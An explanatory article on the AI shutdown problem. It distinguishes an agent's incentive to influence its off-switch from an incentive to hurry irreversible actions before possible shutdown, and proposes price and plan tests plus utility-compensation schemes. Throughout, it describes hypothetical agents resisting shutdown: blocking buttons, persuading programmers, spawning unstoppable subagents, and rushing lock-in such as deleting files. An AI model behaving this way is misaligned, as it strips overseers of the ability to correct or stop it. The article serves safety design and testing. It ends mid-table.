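# Telling an AI agent's incentive to influence its shutdown from its incentive to hurry before it

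## The shutdown problem and the two incentives

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work and also stops when people want it to. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model with access to a browser, a code interpreter and a company's accounts. The problem belongs partly to AI safety and partly to decision theory, the study of how choices depend on preferences and probabilities. The usual statements of the problem cover whether the agent will interfere with its off-switch. They leave out the possibility that an agent that never touches the switch may still hurry because it might be shut down.

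### What a shutdown button does

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes a shutdown button as a device that, when pressed, sends a signal that makes the agent shut down. People can rely on the button if it always works, it stays in their control, and the agent always responds to the signal. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares this provision with the older rules for escalators, process plants and railways.

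A shutdown button is easy to build for simple software. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't prevent them, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. The difficulty begins with agents that can represent and reach their own off-switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note that such an agent could, for example, disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents that have no button. They use "corrigibility" to mean an agent's tolerance of outside correction, of which shutdown is the crudest form. They treated the button as a small model of corrigibility and did not expect engineers to add one to real agents.

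### Why an agent might interfere

The standard explanation relies on expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the 2015 paper, explains the idea with casino bets. A gambler wins either $100 or $10 on the toss of a fair coin, an average of $55. The casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to three quarters if the gambler accepts $90 instead of $100. The new bet is worth $70 on average, so a gambler who cares only about average winnings accepts. If both sides of the coin pay $100, however, better odds on one side are worthless. A gambler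 who let the casino cut one side to $90 in exchange for a three-quarters chance of the other would win only $97.50 on average.

Shutdown presents an agent with a bet of the first kind. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping after making 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of carrying on and making 3, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it loses a paperclip at the outset, but it then has only a 10% chance of stopping with none and a 90% chance of ending with 2, for an average of 1.8. So it resists, even though it has no wish to survive for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that the worry in this argument is self-preservation as a means to a wide range of ends. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version,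 "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The same calculation can also give an agent an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues consider designers who attach a fixed utility to shutting down after the button is pressed. The agent will accept some loss to prevent the press if that utility is too low, or to bring it about if the utility is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. One family of proposals tries to balance the two incentives by compensating the agent with enough utility on shutdown that it loses nothing by stopping. Thornley's theorems extend the difficulty to many agents that are not expected utility maximisers.

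Researchers disagree about how many goals produce this result. Soares and colleagues say almost any utility function does. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues make a related argument that optimal agents tend to avoid states they can't leave, such as shutdown, because these close off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines that argument critically. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the step from goals to behaviour. Staying on may help with one goal without helping the agent's goals taken together, since these might include respect for human preferences. The outcome then depends on how much weight the agent gives each goal. This is a fair objection to a forecast about AI agents in general, but it is less reassuring when judging a proposal for shutdownable agents, because such a proposal has to work even where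 the designers failed to instil the goals they wanted.

### The problem as Soares and Thornley state it

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. They then look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
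3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent maximise the utility function that the programmers wrote for its ordinary work.

They found no function that meets all five.

In Thornley's shorter restatement, the task is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause a button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) still use nearly the same three clauses in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Thorstad makes larger changes. He replaces the button with shutdown requests, limits the problem to specified circumstances, and drops the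 ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent heading for a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

None of Thornley's three requirements limits what the agent may do to the rest of the world before someone presses the shutdown button. The first concerns how the agent responds to the press, the second concerns its dealings with the button, and the third requires only that it otherwise act competently. Suppose an agent wipes a company's archive because that is the quickest way to finish its task, then shuts down without protest when someone presses the button five minutes later. It has met all three requirements. They are suitably narrow for Thornley's subject, which is whether humans keep control of the button, but a proposal can satisfy them and still allow this kind of damage.

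Two other formulations cover some of what the agent does before the shutdown button is pressed. The fourth condition of Soares and colleagues restricts one kind of earlier act, the building of successors. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a property with three parts. The agent obeys a shutdown request. It ensures that the human is "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has lower expected value than stopping it. The agent is also "cautious", meaning that people can always shut it down without ending up, in expectation, below a neutral level of utility. Carey and Everitt added caution because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would have no reason to press the button.

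Caution also restrains hurried acts, because an agent that does grave and permanent damage before the shutdown button is pressed fails the condition. But the restraint is loose, since a quick, irreversible step passes if it leaves people even slightly better off in expectation. Checking the condition also requires knowing what the people affected value, which is much of what the designers found hard to specify in the first place.

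### Influence, haste and lock-in

An agent that knows about its off-switch assigns a probability to being shut down at each possible time, for example 10% during the first hour and 20% during the second. Together, these probabilities are its shutdown distribution.

An agent has an **influence incentive** if it would give something up to change that distribution, whether to prevent shutdown or to cause it. For example, a builder whose client may cancel the job has an influence incentive if he would spend a day's wages on lunches to talk her out of it.

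The requirement that the agent give something up is an essential part of the definition. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to pick each customer's flavour, where the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer who pays shows that she prefers some flavours to others, because a customer with no preference would keep the dollar. The requirement also separates incentives from accidents. Thornley describes a paperclip-making agent that puts its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. People can no longer reach the button, which is a real hazard, but the agent gave up nothing to block it and would have left it alone had it been somewhere else. Having more than one way to shut the agent down deals with most such accidents, but an agent with an influence incentive would have reason to look for the other ways too.

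An agent has a **haste incentive** if, when it cannot influence the shutdown distribution, it shifts toward earlier or less reversible results as early shutdown becomes more likely. Suppose the builder doesn't try to influence his client's decision, but hears that she is close to cancelling. He shows a haste incentive if he pours the foundations on Tuesday instead of waiting for the soil survey due on Thursday.

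Haste in this sense differs from impatience because it is a response to a changed risk. A builder who always pours concrete at the first opportunity, whatever the odds of cancellation, is impatient. The difference matters because Thornley considers training agents to be impatient so that they are less willing to give something up now for influence over a later shutdown. He notes that this would make them less useful. They would also favour early results under every shutdown distribution, and rushed work is no better when impatience is the cause.

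A person can have an incentive to hurry before death without having an incentive to influence when it comes. Agents that satisfy POST have no preference between futures in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time. Thornley compares them with someone who is certain that nothing she does can alter her chance of dying at any given moment. She would see no point in paying a doctor to prolong her life. Yet if she learned that her chances of survival had worsened, she might well finish the short book she could publish this year and abandon the long one.

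**Lock-in** is an arrangement that makes an outcome persist after the agent has stopped. For example, the builder signs a ten-year maintenance contract in his client's name, with no exit clause. She can dismiss him the next morning, but the contract stays in force. A software agent might transfer money irreversibly or delete the only copy of a file. Lock-in is a means, and the incentive to hurry can lead an agent to use it, since it protects a result from the agent's own removal without interfering with the shutdown button.

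Software that keeps running after the agent that wrote it has stopped is a borderline case between a failure to shut down and lock-in. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the programs that control the heavy machinery. If those programs ignore shutdown commands, the machines keep working after the agent stops. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have also stopped, so the running machines would be a failure to shut down on their definition, while a wall the machines had finished would be lock-in on any definition.

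### Why haste matters, and when it does not

People want an off-switch so that they can correct mistakes. If the harm is irreversible and complete before anyone uses the switch, an agent that obeys perfectly is no easier to correct than one that resists.

A stop can come too late even when the machine has no incentives. Perez recounts the case of a man caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before an employee halted the escalator, and he died ten days later. No rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, so regulators limit its speed so that it can stop in time. Perez wants similar limits on AI, in the form of gates and permissions that constrain what a system can do before any stop is needed. A haste incentive reduces the safety margin, because the agent takes the irreversible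 step sooner and leaves people less time to stop it.

Operators are more likely to press the button when they suspect something has gone wrong. An agent that notices their suspicion will assign a higher probability to early shutdown, so its incentive to hurry will grow just as the case for correcting it gets stronger. This follows from the definition, but how strongly real systems behave this way is an empirical question.

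Some haste is harmless or even welcome. An agent that expects an interruption may save its work every five minutes instead of every hour, or write up its notes for whoever takes over. These steps bring results forward, but anyone can reverse them, and they make shutdown easier for the people who order it. Soares and colleagues point out that it is unclear what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Halting the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything could keep parts of the agent running for days. An agent that foresaw the signal and brought its cranes to rest early would spare its operators that choice. A haste incentive is therefore a reason to check which results the agent would bring forward and whether anyone could reverse them, but it is not enough on its own to reject a design.

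### Fast and Slow

To see how the two incentives differ, suppose an agent has to free space on a company's servers and can do it in two ways. Fast deletes the old files outright, which yields a utility of 6 at step 1 and which nobody can undo. Slow copies the files, checks the copies, and only then clears the disks. Its steps are reversible and it yields a utility of 10 at step 3, but it yields nothing if someone stops the agent before then.

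| Option | Utility if the agent stops before step 3 | Utility if it is still running at step 3 | Can people reverse the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 6 | No |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | Yes |

S is the probability that the agent is still running at step 3. The utilities represent only the agent's preferences, and the company may care a great deal about a file that the agent counts as clutter. Neither Slow nor Fast affects the shutdown button or changes S. An agent that chooses Slow when S is high and Fast when S is low therefore breaks none of Thornley's three requirements, even though choosing Fast means the files are gone before anyone can press the button.

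## Two tests for a proposal

An agent that chooses Fast may be hurrying because it expects a shutdown, but it may also be impatient or see nothing wrong with deleting old files. All three explanations fit a single choice, so anyone judging a proposal has to change the agent's situation and see how its behavior changes.

In the **price test**, a tester offers the agent a way to change its shutdown distribution in exchange for something it values, and finds the most it would give up. In the **plan test**, the tester removes every way the agent could influence shutdown, changes only how likely the agent thinks an early shutdown is, and compares the agent's plans. A tester can work through both tests on paper, given a description of the agent's preferences, or run them as experiments on a trained system.

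### Prevent, Leave and Cause

Thornley studies influence in a simple setting he calls a shutdown-influencing state. An agent in this state can leave the shutdown button alone (Leave), try to prevent a press (Prevent), or try to bring one about (Cause, called Press in Thorstad's restatement). For example, the agent might put the chance of a press at 51% if it chooses Leave, 10% if it chooses Prevent and 95% if it chooses Cause. These figures are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent whose button is broken is still in a shutdown-influencing state if it thinks the button works.

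Either the shutdown button is pressed and the agent shuts down at once, or it isn't pressed and the agent carries on. The agent's action changes the chances of these two outcomes but not what follows either one.

Thornley's first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably choose Cause. The reason is easiest to see for an expected utility maximiser. If its expected utility is U without a press and P with one, an action that gives a press probability p is worth U − p(U − P). The best action is therefore the one with the smallest p if U is greater than P, and the one with the largest p if P is greater than U. For example, an agent halfway through Slow gets 10 if it carries on and 0 if it stops, so Prevent is worth 9 to it, Leave 4.9 and Cause 0.5.

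The theorem's conditions concern preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to possible futures:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its actions by those predictions.
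3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two futures that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent does not mind if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
5. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
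6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a smaller one.

In the proof, the two indifference conditions make a press equally good whichever action led to it, and the same holds for no press. Backward Induction then allows the agent to treat each action as a gamble between these two outcomes. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the action that makes the preferred outcome most likely.

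Thornley suggests using the theorem in reverse to look for safe designs. We can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if we are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so it makes sense to ask which condition a proposal's agents violate. Few of the conditions are easy to give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty.

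Thorstad notes that some authors reject Backward Induction as a principle of choice and that others challenge Transitivity and Option Set Independence, but he leaves these disputes aside. He pays more attention to Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which some natural replies to Thornley involve rejecting. He also separates what an agent wants unconditionally from what it wants given a request. For example, a dog that has picked up something foul drops it when its owner asks. An agent might similarly favour Prevent until people ask it to stop and then lose interest in it. A tester should therefore give the agent a chance to influence its shutdown both before and after a shutdown request.

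Thornley's setting leaves no room for haste, because the agent has no work to bring forward between its choice and the possible press.

### What the agent would pay

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent gives up nothing by choosing Prevent, so the slightest preference is enough to make it do so. But real interference uses time, energy and computing power, which Thornley's third theorem takes into account. It shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up results now to influence a later shutdown, and that a more patient agent will give up more.

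His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down straight after finding the 50 facts or idles for a step first. It then prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts and shutting down. So it would give up all 50 facts to keep running for one more step.

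In the running example, the agent's prospects are worth the larger of 6 (from Fast) and 10S (from Slow). Suppose S is 0.49. Slow is then worth 4.9, so the agent's best plan is Fast, which is worth 6. A tester offers to raise S to 0.9. Slow would then be worth 9, so the agent would give up as much as 3 in value for the change.

The offer raises the value of Slow by 4.1, from 4.9 to 9, but the agent won't pay 4.1 because it could get 6 from Fast without the offer. The price test has to compare the agent's best plan before the offer with its best plan after it. Holding the plan fixed would overstate the incentive if that plan was Slow, and miss it entirely if it was Fast.

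A tester can also miss the incentive by offering too little. If the tester offers to raise S from 0.49 to 0.59, Slow is still worth less than 6, so the agent gives up nothing for the increase. It declines because this much influence over its shutdown is no use to it, not because it objects to having influence. A tester needs to include offers large enough to make a different plan worthwhile.

For a similar reason, the tester should make the offer before the agent commits to a plan. Once the agent has deleted the files, it has its 6 whether or not anyone stops it, so it would give up nothing to stay on. An agent that hurries can therefore look indifferent to the shutdown button.

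An agent may also refuse to give anything up for a chance to interfere with the button because its designers trained it to dislike doing so. Suppose this dislike outweighs any gain smaller than 4. The agent then turns down a chance worth 3, even if it has to give up nothing. If the stakes are ten times higher and the dislike is the same, the chance is worth 30 and the agent would give up as much as 26 for it. Thornley warns that an aversion strong enough in training might not stop the agent from taking an unusually attractive opportunity in deployment. The tester should therefore raise the stakes before concluding that the agent has no incentive to influence its shutdown.

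Finally, the tester should offer to make shutdown more likely as well as less likely. The agent in the running example would never give anything up to lower S, because lowering S makes Slow worse and leaves Fast unchanged. But some agents would give something up to bring about shutdown, and a tester who offered only protection from shutdown would not detect this.

### The plan test

To run the plan test, the tester first ensures that the agent cannot influence the shutdown distribution. For instance, a machine the agent cannot reach might decide at random after each step whether to stop the agent. The tester then changes the odds, makes sure the agent knows them, and records what the agent plans to do.

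What an expected utility maximiser should do follows from a simple formula. Let s(t) be the probability that the agent is still running at step t, and r(t) the reward that a plan yields at step t if the agent gets that far. The value of the plan is

s(1) × r(1) + s(2) × r(2) + s(3) × r(3) + …

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applies the same weighting to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. If the agent has a 49% chance of surviving to collect a reward, that reward counts for 49% of its size.

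The agent is certainly still running at step 1, so Fast keeps its full value of 6, while Slow is worth 10S. The agent therefore switches from Slow to Fast when S falls below 0.6.

The agent has to survive two gaps to get from step 1 to step 3. If it has the same chance h of being shut down in each, S is (1 − h)², and the switch comes when h reaches about 0.225.

| Chance of shutdown in each gap (h) | Chance of still running at step 3 (S) | Value of Slow | Value of Fast | Best plan |
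|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | Slow |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 6 | Slow |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 6 | Slow |
| about 0.225 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 6 | Fast |

The agent's plan is the same at h = 0 as at h = 0.2. A tester who tried only these two values would miss the haste of an agent that starts deleting files at a slightly higher h. The switching point is the value of Fast divided by the value of Slow, so it varies from task to task. If Fast yielded 9, the agent would abandon Slow as soon as S fell below 0.9. The tester therefore needs to try a wide range of odds on several tasks that differ in how attractive the quick option is.

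The tester should also control what the agent expects to happen to its work after it stops. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that the economics of uncertain lifetimes also covers people who discount a future reward because someone might break the promise to pay it. Similarly, an agent that expects to be shut down may expect people to undo its work. It might then choose an irreversible action to protect the result, even if a reversible one would be just as quick. To find out whether shutdown or reversal is influencing the agent, the tester can vary the chance of shutdown while holding the chance of reversal constant, then vary the chance of reversal while holding the chance of shutdown constant.

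### Why a constant risk resembles impatience

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) brought uncertainty about how long a person will live into the economic theory of saving. The basic idea is to multiply the utility of future consumption by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* gives a discrete-time version in which survival probabilities are the only source of discounting, as in the formula above.

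If the risk is constant, survival probabilities work exactly like an ordinary discount factor. Someone with a discount factor of 0.7 per step values a reward one step away at 70% of its size, a reward two steps away at 49%, and so on. Someone who is perfectly patient but has a 30% chance of dying in each step values later rewards at the same percentages. Fedus and colleagues show that the equivalence holds for every policy, or rule for choosing actions, that an agent could follow. Halevy shows that in continuous time, a person's overall discount rate at any moment is the sum of a pure preference for earlier rewards and the hazard rate, which is the chance of dying per unit of time for someone who has survived so far.

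Haste and impatience can thus lead to the same choice. An agent that has a discount factor of 0.7 and doesn't expect to be shut down values Slow at 4.9 and chooses Fast. So does a perfectly patient agent that expects a 30% chance of shutdown in each gap. If the tester removes the risk of shutdown and tells both agents, the patient one switches to Slow and the impatient one still chooses Fast. The price test also separates them, because the impatient agent already expects to be running at step 3 and gains nothing from a larger S.

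Most agents could have some of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent exposed to shutdown values Slow at 10 × (0.9 × (1 − h))² and switches to Fast when h reaches about 0.14, at a lower h than a perfectly patient agent would. Impatience therefore makes a hasty switch more likely at moderate levels of risk.

The equivalence with a single discount factor holds only if the agent knows the risk and the risk is constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that having survived so far makes no difference to the agent's future chances of survival only if the hazard rate is constant. If the agent is unsure of the rate, surviving is evidence that the rate is low.

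This can change its plan. Suppose the agent knows that h is 0.25. Then S is about 0.56 and Slow is worth 5.6, so the agent chooses Fast. If it instead thinks h is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average is still 0.25, but S rises to 0.625 because half the time there is no risk. Slow is then worth 6.25, so the agent chooses it. If a tester reports only the average chance of shutdown, readers can't work out which plan is best for the agent.

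If an agent in this example survives the first gap, its estimate of surviving the next gap rises from 75% to about 83%, but it doesn't need to change its plan. Halevy proves that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and has a constant pure discount rate will stick to its original plan, whatever pattern the risk follows. So if such an agent starts on Slow and then switches to a quicker option, it must have learned something besides the fact that it is still running.

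Fedus and colleagues tested the effect of uncertain risk in a small environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and risks dying at every step. The first path gives a reward of 1 after 1 step, the second gives 2 after 4 steps, the third gives 3 after 9 steps, and so on. The hazard rate, which determines the risk of dying, varies between episodes, and the agent cannot observe it. By their formula, the fourth and fifth paths are equally good when the hazard rate averages 0.05, and the second path is best when it averages 0.2.

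They trained their agents without any risk of death and used discounting to represent it. With a discount factor of 0.975, the agent chose the right path but estimated the paths' values poorly, so it could have chosen badly from a different set of paths. For the same reason, we can't reliably infer what an agent expects from a single choice. The experiment also shows that an agent can act as if it expects to be stopped even when its training contained no such risk. The plan test would find no haste incentive in that agent if changing the odds of being stopped made no difference.

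### Control and response in causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define several incentives, two of which correspond closely to influence and haste.

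An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its utility by affecting that variable. To check this, suppose the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If the agent's expected utility would change under every optimal policy, the agent has the incentive. The diagram allows such an incentive whenever a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to utility.

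Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. One remedy is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. No arrow then runs from the user's changed opinions to the system's utility.

They distinguish this incentive from value of control, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from being able to set it. The user's original opinions have value of control because the system would do better with a different user, but it can't change what the user thought before seeing any posts.

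Shutdown works the same way. In the running example, an arrow runs from shutdown to utility because Slow yields nothing if someone stops the agent early. The tester's offer in the price test adds an arrow from the decision to shutdown, which completes the path from the decision to utility and makes a control incentive possible. The plan test has no such arrow, so shutdown still has value of control, but the agent cannot influence it.

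The diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose raising S from 0.49 to 0.9 costs 2. The agent pays and follows Slow, so its utility depends on when it is shut down, and it has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown. At a price of 4, the agent declines and chooses Fast, which yields 6 whenever shutdown comes. By the exact definition it now has no such incentive, although the diagram is the same. The price test is more informative here because it gives the price, 3, at which the agent switches from paying to declining.

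An agent has a response incentive to a variable if some change in that variable would change its decision under every optimal policy. The agent needs to observe the variable, or something the variable affects, and the observation has to be useful. Suppose the operators' suspicion makes an early shutdown more likely and affects the tone of their messages to the agent. If a sharper tone would lead the agent to choose Fast, the agent has a response incentive to their suspicion.

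A response incentive isn't bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an agent to respond to its shutdown button so that it obeys. An agent may also respond to a warning in harmless ways, so a tester has to check how it responds as well as whether it does.

Carey and Everitt draw the shutdown problem as a chain from the agent's first decision to the human's request, then to the agent's second decision, the shutdown and the human's utility. An agent that manipulates the request acts through this chain. An agent that deletes an archive at the first decision affects people without going through the request, so a design that removes the incentive to control the request can leave deleting the archive just as attractive to the agent.

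### When the expectation is a prior belief

Response incentives do not cover every case of haste. An agent might know the odds of shutdown without observing anything on the day, perhaps because it learned them in training. In that case, no arrow runs from anything connected with shutdown to its decision, so it has no response incentive to shutdown by Everitt and colleagues' definition. Yet it would still choose Slow if it had learned that S was 0.81 and Fast if it had learned 0.49.

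The definition misses this because the odds are part of the description of how the shutdown node behaves, not a node in the diagram. Changing when shutdown happens in a particular run doesn't help, since the agent has already made its decision by then.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a diagram with a second layer of nodes for this kind of information. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism node that describes how it depends on the others. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. The cheese's mechanism node contains that probability, and the mechanism node for the mouse's decision contains its rule for choosing a direction. If someone lowers the probability to 10% and the mouse learns of it, the mouse starts going left. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism node to the decision's mechanism node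 represents this dependence.

The same diagram can represent haste. The shutdown distribution is the mechanism node for shutdown, and an arrow runs from that node to the agent's decision rule. If this arrow is present and no arrow runs from the decision to shutdown, the agent adapts its plan to odds it can't influence. The tester then has to check whether higher odds of early shutdown lead to earlier or less reversible results.

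Kenton and colleagues also distinguish pre-policy interventions, which are made before the agent settles on its decision rule, from post-policy interventions, which are made after. The agent can adapt only to the first kind. The plan test requires a pre-policy intervention on the shutdown distribution. An unannounced shutdown in the middle of a task is a post-policy intervention, and it shows whether the agent obeys but not whether it would have hurried if it had known the shutdown was coming.

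A tester could instead brief the agent on the odds, which turns the expectation into an observation. The diagram then needs a node for the briefing, with an arrow to the decision, and an ordinary response incentive is enough to represent the agent's reaction. The practical advantage is that the tester can change the briefing without changing the real odds.

The two approaches can give different results for a trained system. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies produced by reinforcement learning stay fixed after training, and that adapting to new conditions usually requires retraining. Suppose developers train one copy of a system where early shutdown is rare and another where it is common. The second copy might learn to choose Fast every time and ignore any briefing. A test using only briefings would find that copy impatient but not hasty, while comparing the two copies would show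 that the risk of shutdown had made it rush.

### The four combinations

An agent can have both incentives, either one alone, or neither. In the table below, "lever" means any way the agent can change its shutdown distribution.

| | The agent changes its plan because of the risk | The agent keeps its plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent would pay for a lever within its reach** | Both: an ordinary maximiser with the button in reach and S at 0.49. It would pay up to 3 to raise S to 0.9, and otherwise it chooses Fast. | Influence only: the same maximiser with S at 0.81. Slow is still its best plan, but it would pay up to 0.9 to raise S to 0.9. |
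| **The agent has no lever, or no use for one** | Haste only: the same maximiser with S at 0.49 and no lever. It chooses Fast. | Neither: an agent with no stake in shutdown. It chooses Slow at every S and would pay nothing to change S. |

Three of these cells contain an agent with the same preferences, which moves between them when the odds change or when it gains a way to influence its shutdown. In the haste-only cell, this agent still cares whether it is shut down, and if it discovers a way to influence the button, it will behave like the agent in the cell above. An agent could also belong in the haste-only cell because of its preferences, like the person who sees no point in paying a doctor to prolong her life but hurries to finish her short book. So if someone claims that a proposal removes the influence incentive, we need to know whether the agent has stopped wanting influence or merely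 lacks the means.

The agent with S at 0.81 is also in a temporary position. If the operators become suspicious and S falls to 0.5, it will choose Fast unless it can raise its chance of staying on.

An agent can be indifferent to shutdown because of how its work is organised. If the company has a second system that takes over the copying whenever the first one stops, Slow yields 10 at every value of S, so the first agent has no reason to hurry or to give up any value for more time. If the second system finishes the job only 80% of the time, Slow is worth 8 + 2S. This is always more than 6, so the agent never chooses Fast, but it would still give up as much as 0.82 to raise S from 0.49 to 0.9.

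## Proposals that compensate the agent for being shut down

If a second system always finishes the copying, the first agent loses nothing when someone stops it. Utility indifference is a family of methods that aim for the same result by changing the agent's utilities instead of its surroundings. The designers add a compensation term to the agent's utility on shutdown. The agent uses this term only to rank its options, and the term's effect on the two incentives depends on how the designers set its size.

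### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, disabling the explosives would only complicate its plan, and it would probably leave them alone.

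Armstrong's method ties the explosion to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, with two possible results. One result almost certainly sets off the explosives and the other does not. He groups possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within each group, he adjusts the utility of the worlds with the explosive result until their average equals that of the other worlds. An agent whose project is going well therefore receives a large increase in utility if X has the explosive result, and an agent whose project has failed receives a small one. The designers need access to the agent's utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

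Armstrong proves that before X happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of each result. The proof covers haste as well as influence, although he was concerned only with influence. He also warns that an agent able to rewrite itself could keep the adjustment and still defeat its purpose, for example by assigning more utility to defection in worlds where X never happens.

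Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses an indifferent agent to address the related problem of agents manipulating the process by which they learn their values. Soares and colleagues adapted his technique to a shutdown button. Because people choose when to press the button, the problem is harder: the press is no longer a random event unconnected with everything else the agent cares about.

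### Payments fixed in advance

The simplest compensation is a constant reward, C, that the agent receives if someone stops it before step 3, on top of whatever it has already achieved. In the running example, Slow is then worth 10S + C(1 − S) and Fast is worth 6 + C(1 − S). Both gain the same amount, so the agent still switches to Fast when S falls below 0.6, however large C is.

The agent also still has an incentive to influence its shutdown. If C is 10 and S is 0.81, its best plan is Slow, which is worth 10. If a tester offers to guarantee a shutdown before step 3, Fast becomes worth 16, because the agent gets 6 for deleting the files and 10 for being stopped. The agent would give up as much as 6 to bring about its own shutdown. No other value of C solves the problem, because an agent partway through Slow loses 10 if someone stops it, while an agent that has finished Fast loses nothing,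 so they need different amounts of compensation.

Soares and colleagues instead fix the agent's total utility after a press at K, so what the agent achieved earlier doesn't count. Slow is then worth 10S + K(1 − S) and Fast is worth 6S + K(1 − S). Slow is worth 4S more, so the agent chooses it whenever there is any chance of reaching step 3. The haste incentive disappears because deleting the files early no longer protects any utility from shutdown.

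The same agent can still have a strong incentive to influence its shutdown. If K is 4 and S is 0.49, Slow is worth 6.94, and raising S to 0.9 would increase this to 9.4. The agent would give up as much as 2.46 to raise S that much, even though it would never hurry.

Soares and colleagues remove the influence incentive by setting K to the most utility the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here. They note that a value close to this may be good enough if the button is hard to interfere with, but that K has to be more accurate as interference gets easier. K also has to stay accurate as circumstances change. An agent that wins the lottery after the designers choose K has a new reason to avoid shutdown, and one that suffers a setback has a reason to seek it. If a disk fault reduces the value of completing Slow to 7 while K stays at 10, an agent with S at 0.49 would give up as much as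 1.47 units of utility to be sure of being shut down.

### Payments that follow the agent's situation

Soares and colleagues' second version recalculates the payment for the action the agent has actually taken:

payment = expected utility of carrying on − expected utility of shutting down

The first term makes up for what the agent loses by stopping, which removes its reason to prevent a press of the shutdown button. The second cancels whatever it would gain by stopping, which removes its reason to cause a press.

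If someone stops the agent partway through Slow, it has earned nothing and would have earned 10, so the payment is 10. If someone stops it after Fast, it already has its 6 and would have earned nothing more, so the payment is 0. Slow is therefore worth 10 and Fast is worth 6, whatever the value of S.

| Payment on shutdown before step 3 | Value of Slow | Value of Fast | When does the agent choose Fast? | Would it pay to change S? |
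|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10S | 6 | S below 0.6 | Yes |
| Fixed addition, C | 10S + C(1 − S) | 6 + C(1 − S) | S below 0.6 | Yes, for any C |
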